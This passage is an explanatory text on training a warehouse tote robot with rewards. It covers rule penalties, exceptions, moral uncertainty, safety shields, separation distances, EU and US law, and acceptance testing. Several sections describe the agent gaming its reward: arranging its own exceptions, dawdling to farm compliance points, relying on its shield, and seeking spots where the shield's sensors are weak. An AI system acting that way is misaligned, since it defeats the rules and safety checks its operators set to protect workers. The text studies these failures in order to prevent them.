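- If it has entered while a person is there, it must stop and signal within two seconds.

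The walkway rule applies only under a condition, and the forklift exception lifts it. The signal rule matters most when the robot has already broken the walkway rule. Logicians call this a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that arises from breaking another one.

A single penalty for breaking the rules can't express this. Suppose the robot loses 60 points in total, however many rules it breaks. Once it has driven into the walkway past a person, it has lost the 60 points whether or not it signals, so training gives it no reason to signal.

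### Describing the violation

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, give each rule its own deduction. They call the method *normative restraining bolts*, after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It works like this:

1. The system labels each moment with the relevant facts, such as "person in the walkway" and "forklift waiting", and with the robot's action.
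2. An engineer writes down what would violate each rule, in a logic that can express time. For the walkway rule this is ◇(person ∧ enter), meaning that at some point a person is there and the robot enters. For the signal rule it is ◇(person ∧ enter ∧ (¬signal U deadline)), meaning that the robot enters and then doesn't signal until the deadline arrives.
3. A program turns each formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine with a few states that reads the labels and keeps track of how close the robot is to a violation.
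4. When an automaton reaches its violation state, the training system subtracts points from the reward and resets the automaton.

Here is the automaton for the signal rule, with an invented deduction of 20 points:

| State | What happens | Next state | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal owed | The robot enters while a person is there | Signal owed | 0 |
| Signal owed | The robot stops and signals | No signal owed | 0 |
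| Signal owed | Two seconds pass without a signal | Violation, then back to "no signal owed" | −20 |

The policy needs the automaton's state as an input because a camera image of the robot standing in the walkway looks the same whether or not the robot has already signalled.

Without the reset, the automaton would stay in the violation state and the robot would keep losing points whatever it did next. But the reset can also create a gap, because this rule starts only when the robot enters the walkway. A robot that misses the two-second deadline no longer has to signal, however long it stays. Engineers could instead apply the rule whenever the robot is in the walkway, so that it has to signal every two seconds until it leaves.

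An exception gives back the points that the rule takes away. If entering the walkway past a person loses 40 points, the deductions add up as follows:

| What the robot does | Walkway rule | Forklift exception | Signal rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters past a person and drives on | −40 | 0 | −20 | −60 |
| Enters past a person, stops and signals | −40 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Makes way for a forklift, stops and signals | −40 | +40 | 0 | 0 |
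| Makes way for a forklift and drives on | −40 | +40 | −20 | −20 |

The robot now has a reason to signal even after breaking the walkway rule. The exception must include every condition of the rule it lifts. If an engineer left out "while a person is there", the robot would gain 40 points each time it drove into an empty walkway near a forklift, so it would learn to do this repeatedly.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method in a small grid game in which a merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market. Bandits attack in some squares. The merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous square and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked. The researchers made one dangerous area unavoidable. The merchant entered it, gave up its goods, and then avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through that one offered more to collect. The researchers also taught the merchant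 to cut wood only when it had none and to reach the market before sunset. They chose all the deductions by trial and error.

### Why not pay for obedience

Rewarding the robot for following the rules can encourage it to delay its work. Suppose it earns 50 points for a delivery and 1 point for every step in which it breaks no rule. Waiting beside a person for 100 steps then earns 100 points, twice as much as the delivery. Because the robot stops earning points when the attempt ends, it scores more by making the attempt last. Delivering after 300 steps earns 350 points in total, while dawdling until the limit of 1,800 steps and then delivering earns 1,850.

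A step penalty of 1 would only cancel the reward for waiting and leave the robot with no reason to hurry. If engineers deduct points for violations instead, the robot gets no points for waiting, and the step penalty favours the prompt delivery again.

Paying a robot for compliance can fail because the robot also complies with a conditional rule whenever the condition doesn't apply. Neufeld and colleagues found that merchants paid for compliance got stuck in cycles, and they gave an example where no payment works. The merchant starts in a dangerous square. On the way to the market, it can collect ore, which is allowed, and wood, which is forbidden. Each item is worth 50 points when collected and 100 when sold. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the wood alone is worthwhile only if the payment per compliant step exceeds 103.1 points. But the merchant can also stay in the dangerous square,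 fail to escape 15 times and collect the payment each time. Leaving the square is better only if the payment is below 60.0 points.

If the merchant instead loses points for taking the wood, any deduction above 103.1 works, because staying in the square earns nothing. Setting the discount factor to 0.8 would also solve the problem, since any reward between about 76 and 123 would then work. But engineers may have already tuned the discount factor for the main task.

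Deductions can also stop a robot from working if it can't avoid violations. Suppose one delivery in ten forces the robot into the walkway past a person, and it loses 600 points each time. The robot then loses an average of 60 points per delivery but earns only 50, so it scores higher by staying in its charging bay.

### Robots that arrange their own exceptions

The robot can also exploit the forklift exception. Suppose driving through the walkway saves three seconds, or 30 points at one point per step. Without a forklift, entering past a person loses 40 points, so the shortcut isn't worthwhile. But the robot can pull out in front of a forklift, make way by driving into the walkway, stop to signal, and continue along the shortcut. It gains points without breaking any rule as long as signalling takes less than three seconds.

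Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes *norm avoidance*, in which an agent creates the conditions that exempt it from a rule. One of his examples is an automated tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds. Unlike a robot that exploits a faulty sensor, the tram can do this even if the system applies every rule exactly as written.

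His remedy is to keep track of who caused the exception. The robot counts as responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The most complete version of the method then chooses actions by strict priority:

1. Avoid violations.
2. Avoid relying on exceptions for which the robot is responsible, unless it caused them while properly pursuing another goal.
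3. Reach as many goals as possible.
4. Comply with the rule even where an exception applies, if there is a way to do so.
5. Maximise the reward.

This method behaved correctly in all six test cases, while a policy that simply maximised reward did so in only one. However, each case is a diagram with a handful of states where every action has only one possible outcome, and Alcaraz judged the behaviour by the same criteria he had used to design the method. Designers also have to tell the system which states count as goals. The method doesn't cover robots that create exceptions for each other, which an automated forklift and a tote robot might learn to do if they shared a team reward.

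A company can reduce this incentive by replacing the exception with a duty not to block forklifts, and ranking that duty above the walkway rule. Suppose blocking a forklift loses the robot 100 points and entering the walkway loses it 40. The robot still enters the walkway if it has nowhere else to go, but it uses an empty bay if there is one. Under the exception, neither choice would lose points, so the robot would choose whichever was faster. Pulling out in front of a forklift would now gain the robot 30 points but lose it 40 for entering the walkway.

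### Ranking rules that conflict

Choosing such numbers by hand becomes difficult as the number of rules grows. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each rule as a separate objective and calculates the deductions from a ranking. The robot learns one value function per rule, which predicts future violations, and another for output. It then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of these values.

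The method ranks policies by strict priority, comparing expected violations of the top rule first, then those of each lower rule, and finally output. A program then finds the smallest weights that make the policy that ranks best optimal. This extends ethical embedding to several rules.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that, without a ranking of the rules, there is a policy that minimises the violations of every rule if, in every situation, at least one action is best for all the rules at once. This condition fails when a forklift is waiting behind the robot, a person is in the walkway and there is no empty bay, because any action breaks a rule. If the rules are ranked, the condition isn't needed. A policy that respects the ranking always exists, and any policy that is optimal under the calculated weights respects it.

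These guarantees apply to a discounted count, in which later violations matter less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps from now counts as 0.37, so two of them count for less than one violation now. A robot could therefore satisfy the guarantees by postponing a violation, even if it then commits more. The guarantees also assume that the labels are correct and that the robot has found the optimal policy.

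In the merchant game, the top rule was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to avoid dangerous areas. One of the two dangerous areas lay on every route to the market. With only the rule against danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both rules, it went through the unavoidable area and avoided the other.

The calculated weights were 15.5 for the sunset rule and 57.5 for the danger rule, although the sunset rule ranked higher. A rule's weight has to be larger than what the robot would gain by breaking the rule, and the danger rule needed a larger weight because the second dangerous area led to more goods. A manager therefore can't tell from the weights which rule matters more to the company.

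The calculation for these two rules took about two and a half hours on one processor core of a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. It gets much harder with more rules, because the program has to handle every combination of the robot's situation and the automata's states. Ten rules with three states each could multiply the number of situations by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, although many of these combinations may never occur.

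Separate value functions make it easier to change the rules. Engineers can suspend a rule by setting its weight to zero, and restore it later. They may have to recalculate the other weights, but they can skip the slowest part of the calculation. In one test, the merchant had to leave trees alone for the first 15 steps, after which it could cut wood if it had none. It passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and took no more.

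This could be useful for the tote robot if the walkway closes at night. But the stored values predict what happens if the robot keeps following its old policy, so a robot with a suspended rule may not behave as well as one trained without that rule. A new rule still requires training, because the robot has no value function for it.

### From a small grid to a neural network

The merchant's values fit into a table with an entry for each situation and action, but a robot with cameras needs a neural network. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined normative restraining bolts with PPO and with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action. They tested both on the arcade game Pac-Man, in a maze of 5 by 18 squares with two ghosts and a maximum score of 1,795. The player can eat ghosts for extra points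 after swallowing a power pellet.

One rule prohibited eating ghosts. Another required the player to eat one before reaching 100 points, so the two conflicted, with the duty to eat one ranking higher. A contrary-to-duty rule required the player to pause for a turn after eating a ghost. These are the results for PPO, averaged over 20 trained policies:

| Rules | Ghosts eaten per game | Games with no ghost eaten in time | Games won | Average score |
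|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts, but one early | 1.03 | 3.6% | 82% | 909 |
| The same, and pause after eating | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90% | 1,030 |

With the conflicting rules, the best possible result is one ghost per game, and PPO came close. It also almost always paused when it should have. DQN did much worse on the conflict, missing the early ghost in 41% of games and winning only 18%. The choice of training algorithm can therefore affect whether a robot learns a set of rules.

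The player can also fail to use an exception. When the rules allowed eating blue ghosts but not orange ones, the PPO player ate 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 without any rules. The researchers suspect that it had trouble telling the ghosts apart. A tote robot with the same problem might learn to avoid the walkway altogether and so keep blocking forklifts.

Calculating the exact weights wasn't feasible in this maze, so the researchers searched for them. For each set of rules, they tried 100 combinations of deductions between 50 and 5,000 points and trained five policies with each. Training a policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so one search can take around 2,500 core-hours. The theorems also don't cover weights found this way, since a search may miss the best ones.

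Neufeld and colleagues also gave up strict ranking, because it favours a self-driving car that never leaves the garage, as it favoured a tote robot that never left its charging bay. Instead, they scored each policy by adding its game score, as a share of the maximum, to its compliance with each rule, weighted by bʷ. The exponent w is the rule's rank, which is higher for more important rules, and b determines how much rank matters.

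Suppose one tote robot policy has 99.0% compliance with the top rule and 95% with the second, while another has 99.1% and 60%. With b at 10, the first policy scores 100 × 0.990 + 10 × 0.95 = 108.5 before adding output, and the second scores 105.1. The second policy scores higher only if b is above 350. In the maze, raising b improved compliance with the top rule only slightly and made compliance with the lower one much worse. A moderate b is therefore a sensible starting point for a workplace, except for rules that protect people from serious injury.

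In all of these results, the player worked from 83 prepared features, such as the positions of the ghosts. With raw images, it learned single rules and the exception for blue ghosts, but training failed on every set of rules that included a conflict. The deduction for missing the early ghost comes long after the player's mistake, so the player has trouble learning from it. A VLA also works from images, in places far more varied than a maze of 90 squares.

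The researchers also gave the program correct labels. In a warehouse, a camera system would have to distinguish a waiting forklift from a parked one, and each error would cause an undeserved deduction or a missed one.

### Rules in ordinary language

A large language model can judge whether a plan breaks rules written as a supervisor would write them, so nobody has to turn the rules into formulas. Google DeepMind calls such a list of rules a *robot constitution*. In its AutoRT system (2024), a language model proposed tasks for a fleet of robots, and a constitution helped to exclude unsuitable tasks. DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark (2025) tests whether models recognise undesirable robot behaviour in situations generated partly from hospital injury reports.

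A constitution used in this way filters the robot's plans but doesn't train the policy that moves its arms. One advantage is that when the company changes a rule, the change applies to the next plan. But a policy that has learned to prefer the walkway will keep selecting it, and every rejected plan takes time. A check before the robot sets off also can't account for a person who steps into the walkway ten seconds later.

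Engineers can also use the model's judgments to train the robot by turning each one into a deduction from the robot's reward, but this brings back the weaknesses of learned reward models. Rules in ordinary language also leave more room for interpretation. For example, a model has to judge whether "make way for a forklift" applies to a parked one.

Combining the two approaches may be best. The large model would answer narrow questions of fact, such as whether a forklift is waiting to pass, and the automata would apply the rules to its answers. An engineer could then check whether a violation came from a wrong answer or a badly written rule.

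### Is rewarded compliance ethical conduct?

Restraining bolts penalize a robot for breaking rules. Some researchers doubt that a robot trained this way is behaving ethically, even if it never breaks a rule.

In her master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) argues that using rewards for ethics tends to mean judging actions only by their consequences. She wants robots to act on reasons instead. In her example, a delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the water, or find people who have already fallen in and will drown without help.

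The robot has a set of *default rules*. Each links a fact to a duty, which applies unless something more important overrides it. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push. If the robot ignores someone who is drowning, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to help, and the robot adds the missing rule. The judge can also teach it which duty takes priority. Similarly, a supervisor could explain to the tote robot that a waiting forklift is a reason to enter the walkway. The company could then read the robot's reasons, and the robot could apply them in any aisle where the same facts hold.

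The best reply is that this approach still uses a reward, but in a different place. Dargasz proposes to filter the robot's actions to enforce the ban on pushing, but to train the rescue itself with deep reinforcement learning. In her prototype, the judge was a program with fixed rules, so the robot learned priorities that somebody had already written down. Her approach still has a practical advantage over a single penalty, because people can inspect and correct the reasons one at a time. Restraining bolts share part of this advantage, since each has a readable formula.

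Ghasemi and Crowley, who want robots to have lasting good habits, object to rules for a different reason. Someone has to write rules in advance, so they fail in situations nobody foresaw. The walkway rule doesn't cover a person on crutches who has stopped just outside the line, but a robot with a habit of giving people room might still slow down.

But the two also see a need for rules. They propose an architecture in which a filter first blocks anything that violates a non-negotiable constraint, and only then does the robot choose between a policy based on good habits and one that pursues the best outcome. They also ask whether habits can avoid being reduced to a single reward in the end. For their proposal to keep a policy close to a virtuous reference policy, the answer seems to be no. The training maximises

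expected return − λ × L

where L measures the distance from the reference policy. A large enough bonus can outweigh that term, which is a good reason to test robots under changed incentives, as the two recommend.

People also disagree about what is ethical. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) proposes giving a robot several moral theories at once, each with a *credence*, the degree of belief that it is correct. The obvious method of multiplying each theory's reward by its credence and adding them up gives a result that depends on the units each theory's rewards are measured in.

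Suppose the tote robot has 40% credence in judging actions by the time everyone loses and 60% in judging them by the rules they break. It can enter the walkway slowly, wait or take a detour:

| | Enter | Wait | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds lost | −10 | −40 | −16 |
| Rules broken | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, with time in seconds | −4.6 | −16.0 | −6.4 |
| Weighted sum, with time in minutes | −0.67 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
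| Variance voting | −0.48 | −0.13 | +0.61 |

The robot enters the walkway if engineers measure time in seconds but takes the detour if they measure it in minutes, even though nobody's moral views have changed.

*Variance voting* avoids this by putting the theories on a common scale. For each theory, it subtracts the average score of the available actions and divides by the typical spread of the scores. The detour then wins in any unit. (The table uses the spread in this one situation, while Ecoffet and Lehman average it over all the situations the robot meets.)

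They also tried *Nash voting*, in which each theory gets a budget of votes to spend during an attempt. This encourages tactical voting. A theory may spend its whole budget on a slight preference, and an option that is nobody's favourite can't win, even if it is the best compromise. Variance voting avoids this by calculating each theory's votes from its values. Ana, Ben and Carla's votes can't be calculated this way because they can exaggerate.

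The main objection is that people still have to make the important judgements. They must translate each theory into a reward and decide how much credence to give it, based on either the designers' own beliefs or a survey of those affected. The experiments also took place in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems, which are thought experiments about whom a runaway tram should hit. Legal duties shouldn't depend on a vote between moral theories. The method is most useful for choices that the company's rules leave open, such as how much delay to accept for a picker's comfort.

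## Safety limits that do not depend on the reward

A robot can learn from a penalty only after it has done harm, or something that looks like harm to its sensors, on the floor or in simulation. The penalty makes the behaviour less likely but rarely rules it out. Suppose training has reduced the tote robot's chance of driving into someone's path to 1 in 100,000 encounters. If each of a dozen robots meets people 1,000 times a day, one of them will still do it about once every eight days. More practice on the floor would reduce this risk only slowly, because each robot would make the mistake and be penalised for it only about once every 100 days.

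*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated grid that earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. It learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept slipping into lava throughout training. When a program blocked moves that were too risky, the agent slipped only rarely and earned high rewards earlier. But the program could calculate the risk of every move because it had a complete model of the grid. Nobody has such a model of a warehouse, so a robot there needs several protections that fail in different ways.

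### Which protections come first

For the tote robot, a sensible order is:

1. **Simulation.** Engineers let the robot make its worst mistakes where nobody can get hurt. This doesn't help with dangers that the simulator leaves out.
2. **Limits on speed and force.** The motor controller caps both, whatever the policy asks for. A robot with a cap of 1 metre per second can't learn to drive at 2.
3. **A shield.** A program checks each action the policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones.
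4. **Separation monitoring.** Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and a separate controller stops the robot if that distance is too short.
5. **An emergency stop.** A person presses a button when everything else has failed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets a similar order for manufacturers. They must first remove or reduce hazards through the design, then add protective measures, and finally inform users about the remaining risks. Emergency stops may only back up other safeguards, because they can come too late. A robot driving at 2 metres per second, for example, travels about two metres in the second or so that a bystander needs to notice the danger and press a button.

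A new policy should also move from simulation to the real floor in steps. Engineers can first run it in a closed-off aisle at low speed, with a dummy in place of a picker, and then raise the speed while a trained person holds the stop button. The robot should work near people who are busy with other tasks only after these tests. Engineers can confine trials of riskier movements, such as a tighter path around a corner, to simulation or the closed aisle.

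### How much distance the robot needs

Separation monitoring depends on one number, the distance at which the robot must start to stop so that it stands still before a person reaches it. A common way to calculate it is:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed. The robot needs the time t_r to react and t_s to stop, and it travels the distance d_s while braking. C is a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, two robot speeds give these distances:

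| | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 0.4 s | 0.8 s |
| Distance the person walks | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 m |
| Distance the robot drives before braking | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Distance the robot drives while braking | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.30 m | 2.64 m |

The numbers are invented, and engineers should take the exact formula and minimum values for a real installation from the applicable standard.

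The safe distance depends on the load as well as the speed. If a tall stack of totes would topple under hard braking, the robot may have to slow by 1 metre per second every second instead of 2.5. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would then take one second and half a metre to stop, which raises the total safe distance from 1.30 to 2.56 metres. A policy that learns to carry two totes at once can therefore make a previously safe distance too short.

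### Why the fastest robot may deliver less

Suppose a delivery involves 60 metres of driving past three pickers, each standing 1.5 metres from the robot's path. If the robot gets closer to a picker than its speed allows, the monitor stops it until the picker moves on, which takes 15 seconds. Leaving out loading and the time spent changing speed, the results are:

| Driving style | Driving | Waiting | Trips per hour |
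|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 m/s | 60 s | 0 s | 60 |
| Always 2 m/s | 30 s | 45 s | 48 |
| 2 m/s, but 1 m/s for six metres around each picker | 39 s | 0 s | 92 |

Driving at 2 metres per second everywhere would be fastest without the monitor, but the monitor makes it the slowest option, and the best option is to slow down near people. If the monitor is active during training, the robot learns to do this from an ordinary penalty for each second. If engineers leave the monitor out of the simulation, the robot learns to drive fast everywhere and then stops at every picker on the real floor.

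The monitor doesn't prevent all inconsiderate behavior. If pickers step back when the robot approaches, its wait gets shorter, so a reward for speed could teach it to drive up to people until they move. This is a reason to also keep a penalty for intrusions.

### How a shield changes an action

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a rule that gives the set of allowed actions for every state. If the policy's action is in the set, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot takes an allowed action instead.

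*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes two common ways to choose the replacement. If the robot has a short list of options, it takes the allowed one with the highest estimated value. For example, if squeezing past a worker has a value of 0.92, waiting 0.88 and reversing 0.60, and the shield blocks squeezing past, the robot waits. If the action is a number, such as a speed, the robot can use the nearest allowed number. When it proposes 1.5 metres per second at a corner where the limit is 0.8, it drives at 0.8. This keeps the robot moving, but right at the shield's limit, so the limit needs a margin for sensor errors.

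Many shields intervene only when the next action is unsafe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a shield that simulates several steps ahead to choose the best alternative. The tote robot could then avoid a crowded dead-end aisle instead of stopping halfway along it and blocking the way out.

Stopping isn't always safe either, for instance in front of a forklift, so the robot may need a *backup policy* that takes it somewhere safe. In *RECREG* (2026), the robot learns one policy for the task and another for backup. The shield checks proposed actions against an estimate of the states from which the backup policy can keep the robot safe. The method assumes every attempt starts in one of those states. Early in learning, the estimate can be wrong and let unsafe actions through, which is another reason to start in simulation.

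When a shield learns from experience, the robot has to try a blocked action to find out whether it is safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a trade-off between safety and exploration. Around people, engineers should normally favour safety by collecting the data elsewhere and checking each new version of the shield before installing it. The method in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* likewise accepts an updated shield only if it passes a certification test.

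### How a robot comes to rely on its shield

Suppose the tote robot proposes to pass a picker at full speed, but the shield slows it down and the robot gets through in 26 seconds. It would have taken just as long if it had slowed down by itself. What the robot learns from this depends on which action the training system records.

If the system records the proposed action, full speed appears to take 26 seconds and cause no harm, so the robot has no reason to stop proposing it. According to *RECREG*, an earlier method called Recovery RL handles interventions this way, treating them as part of the environment. *RECREG* argues that this doesn't solve the problem, and instead changes the rule for updating the value function to account for safety.

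*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that the value function learn from the action the robot actually carried out. The robot then learns the true value of slowing down. But it doesn't learn what would have happened at full speed, so if its value function overestimates the value of full speed, the robot may keep proposing it.

Relying on the shield alone is dangerous because it sometimes misses people. Suppose it misses 1% of them, and the dozen robots have 12,000 encounters a day between them. Robots that always propose full speed will pass someone at full speed 120 times a day. If the robots slow down by themselves in 98% of encounters, this falls to about 2.4 times a day, assuming the policy and the shield fail independently. Their failures are not independent if they use the same camera, because a dirty lens can disable both.

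Engineers can subtract a few points each time the shield steps in, which gives the robot a reason to slow down on its own. With a deduction of 2, the return is −28 if the robot proposes full speed and −26 if it slows down. But as with a penalty for each press of the stop button, the robot may learn to prefer places where the shield's sensors work badly.

It may be safer to store the action the shield substitutes as an example for the policy to copy, as with human corrections. Engineers should also log how often the shield overrides the policy and run the policy in simulation with the shield off. If near misses rise sharply there, the policy has learned to rely on the shield for safety.

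### Standards and US law

ISO 10218 is an international safety standard for industrial robots. Its two parts came out in new editions in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robots themselves, and Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers robot applications and cells. The new Part 2 includes material on robots that work close to people, which used to be in a separate document. IBF Solutions, a compliance-software company, lists three ways of working that it covers:

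- A person guides the robot by hand.
- The robot monitors its speed and its distance from people.
- The robot may touch people, but with limited power and force.

The tote robot combines arms with a driving base, so standards for driverless trucks, such as ISO 3691-4, may apply to it as well.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty applies however the robot learned its behaviour. A standard isn't a law by itself, but an employer who ignores a published one will find it harder to argue that nobody recognised the hazard. *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (Control Design, 2025) reported that work was under way to adopt the new ISO 10218 as R15.06 in the United States and Z434 in Canada.

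### What European law requires of robots that learn

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Retailers may still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old rules before that date. Several of its requirements affect the tote robot directly:

- Depending on the risk assessment, the robot must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both.
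- A remote supervisor may start or stop the robot or move it to a safe position, but nothing else. The robot must not run without this supervision where the requirement applies.
- The design must keep stress and fatigue for operators as low as possible, and avoid a work rate set by the machine.

The last requirement limits how a company can use a reward for throughput. A fleet that feeds a packing station faster and faster may conflict with this requirement even if it meets every separation distance.

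Under the regulation, the manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. A robot with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its defined task and movement space. So the tote robot may learn a better route but not a shorter separation distance.

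If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as detecting people so that the robot can brake, an independent body must take part in the conformity assessment. The manufacturer of a conventional person detector can do the assessment alone if it follows the relevant harmonised standards. This is a good reason to build separation monitoring from conventional sensors and keep the learned policy out of it.

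The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. The phrase suggests a system that changes after installation, but Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, a testing company's reading of the law, says that a model with fixed parameters may also count if its training taught it to respond flexibly. The law firm Gowling WLG goes further in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), saying that any use of machine learning for safety functions will need certification. The European Commission's non-binding guide may settle the question, but the Commission had published only some chapters by November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The chapter on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from the editorial group, and the chapter on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished. Until the question is settled, a cautious manufacturer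 should assume that a learned person detector needs outside assessment.

### The delayed AI rules

The EU's AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, which include software that assigns tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

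The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where these requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. A separate proposal (Council of the European Union, 2026) would amend the Machinery Regulation's provisions on digitalisation and common specifications.

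Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection until 2028. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but adds that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

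The criticism is partly right. The Machinery Regulation already has rules for safety components that learn, and requires certain systems to keep data on their safety decisions for a year. But manufacturers keep this data only to prove compliance to a national authority that asks for it, and the provision gives injured workers and safety representatives no right to see it. The regulation also lacks the AI Act's detailed requirements on training data and quality management.

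### Retraining a robot after approval

A company that improves its robots with rewards will retrain them many times, so it has to know when a new policy needs a new assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, the test is whether the change is a *substantial modification*. A software update can be one, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change.
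- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer and must carry out the conformity assessment. A warehouse that retrains its own robots could therefore take on duties it never expected. These are likely outcomes for the tote robot, though each would depend on the actual risk assessment:

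| Change | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| The policy grips totes better, with the same speed and load | No substantial modification |
| The policy carries two totes at once and the robot now needs a wider base | Substantial, unless the manufacturer planned for it |
| The company doubles the speed limit and has to connect new sensors to the safety controller | Substantial, unless the manufacturer planned for it |
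| Engineers retrain a network that detects people | Probably needs another look by the independent body |

The definition excludes planned changes, so manufacturers can make later retraining easier by describing it in the original risk assessment. If a robot is designed to change its own behaviour, that assessment must already cover hazards from any foreseeable change. A buyer should ask which tasks, loads, speeds and areas it includes. Most retraining shouldn't require new approval as long as the new policy stays within them and separate devices enforce the safety limits.

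Even then, the company should check that the old limits still protect people. Engineers can load the robot with the heaviest and tallest stack the new policy carries, measure its stopping distance and recalculate the separation distance. If they also update any safety software, the regulation requires a log of the uploaded versions to remain available for five years.

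## Testing output, conduct and effects on co-workers

A retrained policy can meet every legal requirement and still deliver fewer totes than the old one, or make the packers' work harder. A company should therefore run its own test before it puts any new or retrained policy on its robots.

### An acceptance procedure

For the tote robot, the test could have five steps:

1. **Fix the measures before training.** The company writes down what counts as a success, a violation and each kind of failure, and what results the policy must reach. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, for example, a robot arranging flowers failed if it moved the vase more than two centimetres.
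2. **Use judges that had no part in training.** If a reward model scored the training attempts, then people, barcode readers or packers' damage reports should score the test.
3. **Test on robots and sites that supplied no training data.** A policy may depend on details of the robots and rooms it learned in.
4. **Run a limited trial beside people.** The old and new policies take turns on randomly chosen shifts, so that a quiet week doesn't make the new one look better. The company decides in advance what would end the trial, such as any contact with a person.
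5. **Keep measuring afterwards.** People check a random sample of deliveries every week, and the company keeps asking workers about the robots.

A team that chooses its measures after seeing the results can mistake luck for progress. With ten independent measures and the usual 5% threshold for significance, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" change even if nothing has changed.

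Testing a policy on robots that collected none of its training data can reveal failures that tests on the training robots miss. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested stool assembly on two such robots. A policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 63% of attempts. After further training with human corrections on a single robot, it succeeded in 2 of 120. When the corrections came from eight robots, it succeeded in 80%. The researchers suspect that the single-robot policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

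Two test robots are a small sample. After training with RECAP, one succeeded at phone charging in 45 of 60 attempts and the other in 54. Both were the same model, so a company with several warehouses should test in a building where the policy was not trained.

Comparisons with people need similar care, because a company that picked its own reference operator could make almost any policy look better or worse than a human. In the same study, six people steered the robots by remote control as a reference. On phone packaging, the best succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the worst in 5.

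### Counting each kind of failure

An average can improve while one kind of failure becomes more common. Here are invented results for two policies with 1,000 deliveries each:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped or tipped totes | 45 | 15 |
| Late deliveries | 30 | 13 |
| Wrong totes | 5 | 20 |
| All failures | 80 | 48 |

The success rate rises from 92.0% to 95.2%, but the robot brings the wrong tote four times as often. This increase, from 5 to 20, is probably too large to be due to chance, and the robot arm had a similar increase in wrong-drawer errors. The company should set a separate limit for wrong totes.

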